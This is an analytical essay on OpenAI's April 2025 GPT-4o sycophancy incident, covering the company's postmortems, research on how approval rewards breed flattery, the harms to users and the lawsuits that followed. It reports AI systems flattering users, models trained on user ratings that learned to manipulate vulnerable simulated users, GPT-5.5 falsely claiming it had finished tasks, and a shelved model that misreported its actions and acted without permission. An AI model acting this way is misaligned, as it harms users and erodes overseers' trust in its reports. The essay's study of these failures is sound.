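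Jessica thought OpenAI was naive to treat personality as separate from safety, though she granted that the effects of a new tone are harder to foresee than those of specific harmful information. OpenAI concedes her main point by making behavior problems grounds for blocking a launch. Her doubts about giving testers' unease more weight are harder to answer. She expects people's sense of what is appropriate in a chatbot to shift as they learn what models can do, and to vary from person to person, so the testers' unease may be an unreliable guide. OpenAI's evidence for trusting it more is that the testers were right in April, but the company doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

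Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees and attributes the sycophancy to a simple training and evaluation error. He cites, among other evidence, his impression from leading people who train model behavior at several labs that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is weak support, because they would be unlikely to tell a newsletter writer otherwise.

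OpenAI says the effects were "not intended", and nothing in either post contradicts that. But if users' approval was enough to decide the release, OpenAI could have released a sycophantic model without anyone wanting one. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what it looks at in an A/B test, but doesn't say what those patterns were in April or how much weight it gave them.

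## Does OpenAI's explanation of the cause hold up?

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Several independent studies support its central idea, that a model trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them. But none of them examined the training behind the April update, and OpenAI has released too little information for outsiders to tell how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

### What OpenAI claims

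In its second post, OpenAI says the April update combined several candidate improvements, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had "looked beneficial individually", but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It describes only one of the changes further, a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

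OpenAI hedges nearly every step of its explanation. It calls it an "early assessment", says each change "may have played a part", and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly. It doesn't say what the primary signal measures, or how fresher data could make a model sycophantic.

The hedges are sensible in an account published a week after the rollout, but they make the account hard to disprove. If someone showed that the thumbs ratings had barely mattered, OpenAI could still point to memory, fresher data or the unnamed "others". It is easier to test the narrower question of whether a modest reward for user approval could undo a restraint on sycophancy that had worked before, even though each change passed its own tests.

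### How approval can outweigh candor

Suppose training scores each answer with a weighted average of two signals:

R = (1 − w)P + wU

R is the total reward, P is the primary signal's score, U is a score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1. For the user with the weak essay, the frank answer might have P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, and the flattering one P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it combines its signals.

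| Weight on approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w, so they tie at w = 0.375. Above that, the flattering answer has the higher total, even though the frank one still scores higher on the primary signal by the same margin. Any weight on approval reduces the weight on everything else, so it weakens the primary signal even if nobody removes or damages that signal.

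The same arithmetic shows how two changes can each look harmless when tested separately but together favor the flattering answer. With only the approval reward added, at w = 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.68 to 0.62. If a different change instead makes the primary signal slightly more lenient, raising the flattering answer's P from 0.5 to 0.6, the frank answer leads by 0.8 to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.68.

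*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method. Developers reward high-scoring answers but penalize the model for straying too far from its starting behavior, so training doesn't simply pick the highest-scoring answer. In the idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βR), where R is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

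Suppose the starting model gives the frank and the flattering answer equally often, and β is 10. With the original scores and w = 0.3, training cuts the flattering answer's share from 50% to about 35%. With w = 0.5, training raises it to about 73%. A small shift in the weights can therefore determine whether training reduces or increases flattery. But if the starting model flatters only once in a thousand answers, training with w = 0.5 raises that to less than three in a thousand. Shapira and colleagues state formally that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always answers the same way.

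GPT-4o's initial rate of sycophancy was probably higher than one in a thousand. Altman's complaint of 27 April also covered the late-March version, which predated the thumbs reward, so the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check only loosely. The April changes could still have made things much worse, since the new reward would have had more flattery to amplify. But some of the cause must predate those changes, and neither of OpenAI's posts explains the earlier sycophancy.

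### Why the A/B test looked good

Everything the A/B test measured (ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use) is close to U, which the new reward had just trained the model to raise. The flattering answer scores 0.9 on approval and the frank one 0.4, so a more flattering model gets a better result. The test largely repeated the measurement used in training, so it was unlikely to reveal a flaw in that measurement.

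A model that had improved would also have done well, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the good result whether its model was better or only more flattering. It needed a measure on which a flattering model would score worse. It could have asked users two weeks later whether the advice had worked, or had people who knew the subject grade a sample of answers. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" for sycophancy. The Times reported that users preferred HH and came back to it more often, as this explanation predicts.

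An A/B test can sometimes reveal that a model has learned to exploit its reward, as one did at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Meta's apps. On user traffic, Meta's reward model (a model that predicts which answers people will prefer) rated version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, a measure of how regularly people used the characters barely changed, and a measure of how much they used them fell by 2.9%.

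Meta's test worked because the overtrained model failed to please people, whereas GPT-4o's users liked its sycophancy, at least during a small trial. An engagement test can catch a chatbot that bores or irritates people, but it's a poor way to catch one that flatters them.

### Do people really prefer agreement?

OpenAI's explanation requires that users' approval favors flattery. The best-known evidence that it does comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset made by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. People had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors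 of which answer people preferred. But the effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6%. People also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

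Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, but two kinds fell when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 sampled answers. A reward can apparently reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another. OpenAI's primary signal might likewise have limited blatant flattery while doing little about subtler kinds. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so the rewards can't be the whole cause.

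More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human preferences, after checking that its grades matched the majority view of three human graders on 92% of 299 examples. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore warranted.

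A weak average preference for agreement can still make a model sycophantic, because the preference varies widely between prompts. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

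The researchers instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers, so the 30–40% figure measures how the reward models scored those answers, not how often a chatbot would flatter someone unprompted. None of these reward models was OpenAI's.

### Are thumbs ratings a special problem?

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating answers to their own questions, whereas paid raters often judge other people's conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it.

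Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues tentatively support the conjecture. Where users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from annotators in five countries. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and over all claims the gap was larger in Anthropic's data than in Chatbot Arena.

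OpenAI's defense of the ratings has a gap, because a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that sycophancy may arise because the same reward combines dissatisfaction with false content and dissatisfaction with social discomfort. One user might give a thumbs-down because ChatGPT got a date wrong, and another because it said their essay needed rewriting. Training would discourage both kinds of answer. The paper doesn't test its proposal.

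About six months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. At first, the model behaved safely in almost all the test situations. In therapy-style conversations, some simulated users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage those users.

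The researchers then tested a case where only 2% of the users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Similar harms emerged in models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues tried to counter the harmful behavior by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The behavior barely fell in the therapy conversations, even though the models' scores on published safety tests improved. Even without the added safety data, the trained models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before. This gives some force to Adler's question about what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

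The experiment still differs from what OpenAI did. It involved no real users, and in the main runs user approval was the whole reward (w = 1), whereas OpenAI added approval to an existing mix of reward signals. The results also differed, because GPT-4o flattered people so broadly that they noticed within days. Williams and colleagues show that thumbs ratings can teach a model to behave very badly, but not how much weight on those ratings would have been enough to produce HH.

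Meta's experience is closer to OpenAI's because it involved a real product and a similar set of rewards. Nie and colleagues used a reward model trained on annotators' choices as the primary signal, and experimented with auxiliary signals from users' behavior, including thumbs-up reactions. In a small study, the model that predicted thumbs-up reactions agreed closely with the primary model. A developer could easily have taken this as a sign that the thumbs-up model was safe to train on.

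Meta decided that its thumbs-up predictor was unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so the predictor gave pleasantries high scores. Users also tended to react to the final answer and not to an AI character's clarifying questions, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. Its scores sometimes reflected how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which has little to do with the quality of the latest answer. Meta kept the predictor only as an extra score for ranking sampled answers when building training data.

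This is good evidence for OpenAI's account, partly because Meta was openly trying to increase engagement and had a strong reason to use the ratings if they worked. But Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases. They also cite OpenAI's post and say that the ratings at the end of conversations reproduced ChatGPT's problem, so they already had OpenAI's explanation in mind when they interpreted their results. And people may rate a character on Instagram differently from an assistant helping them with their taxes.

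*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't fully separate "better" from "more agreeable". That claim seems too strong, since Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavored agreement with invalid moral claims. Their choices suggest that it matters which people a developer asks and what questions it gives them.

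### Could the other changes have done it?

OpenAI may have been too cautious about memory's role. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to tempt them into agreeing with a particular invented user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. A profile of a different person made little difference. The average increase shrank to 2.42 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science, math and coding separated the profile from the question.

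The profiles in this study were tidy and directly relevant, whereas a real user's saved memories might be unrelated to the question, such as a note about a peanut allergy. The study also measures how a model responds to a profile, while OpenAI was describing changes to the model's training. If the April training taught GPT-4o to rely more on what it knew about a user, the effect could have grown, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

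The primary signal might have contributed to the sycophancy. Developers often have a language model grade answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such criteria can encourage sycophancy. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to do so, such as supportiveness, and had a Claude model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training on criteria that emphasized these values, and 36.9% after training on criteria that emphasized their opposites. The difference is small, and for 20 values picked at random the effect went in both directions. But it shows that a primary signal based on admirable values can push a model toward agreement, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its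 primary signal consisted of.

Fresher data is the hardest of the named changes to connect with flattery, but an experiment with emojis suggests one way it could have contributed. Nie and colleagues hid every emoji from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them, and the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. If OpenAI's fresher data included conversations in which GPT-4o was already flattering people, the new version could have learned to flatter in the same way. This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't describe the data.

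### What can't outsiders check?

Outsiders don't know how OpenAI weighted its reward signals, so they can't tell whether approval made up 5% of the total or half of it. They also don't have the results of any ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one change, retrain the model and see whether the fault remains. They can't run these experiments themselves without OpenAI's training data and reward signals. How much memory contributed is especially hard to estimate, because it depends on both the training and what ChatGPT had stored about each user.

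OpenAI says it often tests many minor adjustments independently before combining them into one model. If it did so for this update, versions of GPT-4o with only one of the changes probably existed in April 2025. OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test on each version and published the scores, which would have given competitors little useful information.

The scores would also show whether any change that "looked beneficial individually" made the model flatter people on its own, which OpenAI could have missed without a sycophancy test. If the version with only the thumbs reward was already flattering, combining the changes was mostly irrelevant to the failure, and OpenAI had failed to look for the fault. If only the combined model flattered people, OpenAI's account would be right, and testing changes one at a time would be unsafe even with a good test. Meta's trouble with thumbs ratings makes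 the first possibility at least as likely as the second.

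## What did the postmortems leave out?

The biggest omission was that the model OpenAI restored on 29 April was sycophantic too. OpenAI also didn't mention that its executives had been getting strange emails from users since March, or that it judged ChatGPT partly by how often people came back. Most of this emerged from Hill and Valentino-DeVries's November 2025 investigation and a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Both rely heavily on unnamed current and former employees, so readers have to take some details on trust.

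### The emails and the study

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman passed the emails to a few deputies to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had alerted the company to the behavior, which was new.

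OpenAI released GG on 27 March. Many of the emails were about an even older version, unless nearly all of them arrived in the last five days of March. Something was probably wrong well before the April update and its reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In OpenAI's defense, emails from delighted users don't sound like fault reports, and the executives may not have connected them with sycophancy until after the rollback. But Altman had seen the emails by 2 May, when the company wrote that it had learned from the launch how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A reader would assume from that statement that the April launch was the first warning.

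OpenAI had research evidence too. Its safety researchers and a team at MIT had analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may turn to a chatbot more. But the researchers published the finding in March, about a month before HH came out. They also suggested nudging users to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was set aside for months.

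In its second post, OpenAI mentions its research on emotional reliance but does not indicate that the research already had a result, or that the result was a reason to be careful about treating heavy use as a success.

### How often people came back

In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, wanted to know how often people used it each hour, day, week and month, and OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm that it later bought. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. HH did well on that measure in its A/B test, according to four employees.

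OpenAI says in its posts that users seemed to like the model, but it doesn't say that they came back more often. This matters because returning users are worth money to the company. Suppose someone who used to open ChatGPT three days a week starts opening it every day because it keeps telling them they're a genius. The daily return rate goes up, just as it would if ChatGPT had become better at fixing their spreadsheets.

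Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the reporters that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is a fair reason to look at the return rate, but a poor reason to trust it when the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone has said that something feels off.

Nathan Lambert had the impression that the people who train models' behavior don't think about user retention, but OpenAI's product team thought about it a lot. People who had helped train GPT-4o told the Journal that the company credited the model with helping cause big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

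The return rate gave OpenAI a commercial motive for believing the A/B test, and the company left that motive out when it explained why it had believed the test. The evidence doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted HH to flatter people, or how heavily the return rate counted in the decision to launch. It shows only that OpenAI gave the metrics as a whole more weight than the testers' doubts.

### The testers and the Slack channel

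The posts and the later reporting conflict most sharply over what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

The reporters also write that the team thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave users extravagant approval. That is close to a definition of sycophancy, and much more specific than saying the model "felt" slightly off. If the testers put it that way before the launch, OpenAI understated their warning. But the reporters attribute only the remark that HH felt off to a member of the team. They give no source for the fuller description, which may include things people understood only afterwards.

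OpenAI and the three employees could both be telling the truth, because the channel may be older than HH. OpenAI says in the same sentence as its denial that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a channel would be an obvious place to do so. The team could have worried about sycophancy in general, tried HH, and reported only that its tone was strange.

Alternatively, the team may have complained about HH's flattery in the channel without recording it as a test result. OpenAI denied only that sycophancy was "explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". That denial would still be true if someone had written in Slack that HH was gushing and then told the people running the launch that the tone needed work.

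It's also possible that the team created the channel after the public complaints began. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention it before they describe the launch decision, which suggests an earlier date, but they don't say when the team created it.

An older channel or an informal complaint seems more likely than a lie, because OpenAI had already volunteered that it overruled its testers and had little to gain by lying about the details. But if the complaint was informal, OpenAI's sentence was accurate and still misled readers about what its staff knew.

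The channel's date, any messages about HH from before 24 April and the testers' written comments would each do much to settle this. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law asked what internal reports of sycophantic behavior existed, what OpenAI had done about them and who had authorized the release. Turley was overseeing the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say that he made the final decision. People now suing OpenAI may eventually get the messages through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents.

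### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

OpenAI could have foreseen the general problem. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI didn't have one three years later. It could have used an existing test, since Georgetown Law links to two public sets of sycophancy tests, one of them Anthropic's. OpenAI was already working on its own, and its main conclusion after HH was that it had to work faster.

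It's less clear that an off-the-shelf test would have caught HH. Anthropic's public test mostly checks whether a model adopts an invented user's opinions on topics like politics and philosophy. A model could pass it and still call a terrible business plan brilliant. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate simulated users often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests, so such a test might have given OpenAI another good score to weigh against its testers' unease.

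But OpenAI could have based a test on its own rules. The Model Spec says that a model asked to critique someone's work should act as a sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". The company could have collected a hundred bad essays and business plans, asked HH and GG for an opinion on each, and counted how often each model said they were good.

OpenAI also had early warnings about emotional dependence. In 2020, it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only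 foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's defense that it hadn't seen much personal use until recently looks even weaker given that its staff were arguing about vulnerable users in 2020.

### Did going back to GG fix the problem?

The most obvious symptoms eased after the rollback. When a CNN (2025) reporter then asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, it offered to explore the idea metaphorically but said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote in *Personality and Persuasion* (One Useful Thing) that GPT-4o no longer always treated him as brilliant. Both are single impressions, and a question about being a god is the sort of blatant case a chatbot should get right first. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was still asking on 8 May whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed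 now".

Altman had already included GG in his complaint about sycophancy. The Journal reported that "the model remained sycophantic" after the rollback, but it didn't describe a test. OpenAI told users only that the restored version was more balanced.

The posts also don't disclose that OpenAI had to choose how far to roll the model back. It kept GG for its gains in math, science and coding. The January version might have been less sycophantic, but the March emails suggest that it had its own problems, and OpenAI has published no comparison of the two. OpenAI could have said frankly that the restored model still flattered people too much, that going further back would remove some of its abilities, and that users should treat its praise with caution in the meantime.

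The Journal also offers a possible reason why GPT-4o was sycophantic before the thumbs reward existed. People involved in the training said researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. Users' approval could therefore have shaped the model even without the thumbs reward. This would also help reconcile the two posts' different descriptions of user feedback. The Journal doesn't say which updates used the comparisons, so this remains a guess.

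Later tests support the view that GPT-4o stayed sycophantic, but they can't isolate GG. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in the ordinary chat interface in autumn 2025. GPT-4o was more sycophantic and pushed back less, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o by then, and the researchers couldn't include HH. Results can also change quickly. When the researchers tested the models through the API, which outside developers use, GPT-5's behavior was the reverse of what another team had measured less than two months earlier, while GPT-4o's was about the same.

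Outsiders can't run the comparison that would settle the matter because they have no fixed copy of GG to test. As of August 2026, OpenAI still hadn't released the dated copy it had promised, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

HH was ChatGPT's default model for less than a week. Some version of GPT-4o then remained the default for more than three months, until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that this was partly because OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

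### Whom did GPT-4o harm?

OpenAI's posts mention harm only as a risk, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT assured a woman in Maine that she could contact spirits, and it persuaded an accountant in New York to consider that he might be living in a simulation.

The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, and told the Journal that most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The lists of cases may also overlap, so adding them together could count some cases twice.

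Delusional conversations also began before April 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023. In dozens of them, the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims. People choose what to post, so the analysis is weak evidence of how common such conversations were.

These collections show that people had crises while talking to ChatGPT and that it sometimes encouraged their beliefs, but not how many of those people would have become ill anyway. Some people also credit GPT-4o with helping them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. Nobody knows what he would have done without it, either.

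On 2 May 2025 OpenAI couldn't have known about most of this, because much of it hadn't happened yet. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore had no figure for harm to withhold from the postmortems, but it should have said that it had none. Readers could reasonably have taken its silence to mean that it had checked and found nothing serious.

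The company later estimated, from a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes people who showed these signs for any reason, and it came too late to measure HH or GG. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

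### The lawsuits

The plaintiffs' dates help separate HH from GPT-4o in general. The table combines cases from Hill and Valentino-DeVries with three other sources: Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian summary of the Times's report on seven suits filed in November 2025; CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*; and Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The events are largely undisputed, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that ChatGPT caused them.

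| Person | What happened | When, in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicide | Discussed suicide with ChatGPT from March; died on 11 April |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusion about a mathematical discovery | Three weeks in May |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Accidental overdose | May |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicide | July |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Psychosis, then suicide | Came to believe in April that ChatGPT was conscious; died in August |
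| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Suicide | August, after a month of conversations about it |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killed his mother and himself | August |

Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH. The other deaths all came after the rollback. Ceccanti's case is the most likely to involve HH, because he had used ChatGPT for years without trouble before April, but his change could just as well have begun under GG. Nobody has shown that HH caused a particular death or illness. If the plaintiffs are right, most of the damage came from versions that OpenAI's two posts describe as more balanced or don't discuss.

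Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation either. After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Neither postmortem mentions this weakness, which could lead a chatbot to give dangerous help even if it never flattered anyone.

In early 2026 a California court grouped many of the cases under one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12, while the Journal reports 13. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Grouping the cases doesn't indicate whether they have merit, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out from the defense side. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's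 estate go ahead alongside the state suit over his mother's death, but that ruling doesn't indicate merit either.

More suits have followed, including three that IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported in October, over a 15-year-old's suicide and two cases of psychosis. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that eight states have also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly. Some of the newer private suits have little to do with flattery. In one, described in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Reports up to mid-October 2026 show no court ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or illnesses.

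OpenAI has denied in court that it caused Raine's death. In public it has mostly expressed sympathy and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real help. After Nelson's parents sued in May 2026, a spokesperson told CNA the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The parents say ChatGPT at first refused to advise their son on drugs, but began telling him about doses and combinations after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024.

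## Did OpenAI do what it promised?

OpenAI built the sycophancy test it had lacked and used it on its next big model, GPT-5, about three months after the second postmortem. It only partly kept some of its other promises, and two of the six are too vague for an outsider to check.

Most of the evidence is in system cards, the reports on training and safety tests that OpenAI publishes with its models. Four are relevant here: the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025); the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May; *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the models that took over everyday ChatGPT conversations in August; and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. Because OpenAI wrote all four, they are better evidence of what it tests for than of how well its models behave.

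| Promise of 2 May 2025 | Verdict | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Let bad behavior block a launch | Partly kept | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card |
| Add an opt-in alpha phase | Not checkable | OpenAI's post of 2 May, which says only "in some cases" |
| Give spot checks more weight | Not checkable | OpenAI's post of 2 May, which sets no measure |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept | OpenAI's GPT-5 card |
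| Test whether models follow the Model Spec | Partly kept | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card |
| Announce every update, with its limitations | Partly kept | *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process (outside the six) | Kept for GPT-5, unclear since | OpenAI's GPT-5 card |

### When does bad behavior stop a launch?

OpenAI's first promise was that faults such as deception and personality problems could block a launch even when the A/B test looked good.

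The ChatGPT update of 6 August 2026 is a useful test of that promise. Before the release, OpenAI ran long conversations about self-harm with simulated users and checked each of the model's replies against its safety policies. The share of replies that broke those policies rose from 3.3% for the previous version to 9.9% for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase OpenAI says was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in "online experimentation" and would keep investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results.

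This looks a lot like April 2025, in that one kind of test suggested a problem while the results from real users were reassuring. Two differences favor OpenAI. The A/B test of HH measured whether people liked the model, whereas the 2026 trial checked for bad replies. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on them than the May 2026 version of ChatGPT's everyday model, which scored 85.2%.

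But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a trial could easily miss a real increase unless the trial was very large, and OpenAI doesn't say how large it was. The decision may have been reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a commitment to block launches based on "proxy measurements" even when the A/B test looks good.

GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, raises a similar doubt about deception. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave it an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents showed a similar pattern. If OpenAI knew this before the launch, it released the model despite a fourfold increase in false claims. The promise sets no threshold,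 so releasing such a model doesn't clearly break it.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI did cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision, drawing partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and Pearl (2026) summarizes the report in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was apparently less lazy than its predecessor, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

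If someone asks such a model to tidy their inbox, it might delete a year of messages without asking and then report that it had only archived them. Jain told the Journal that there is a trade-off, because a model that always stays within its instructions may also give up at the first obstacle.

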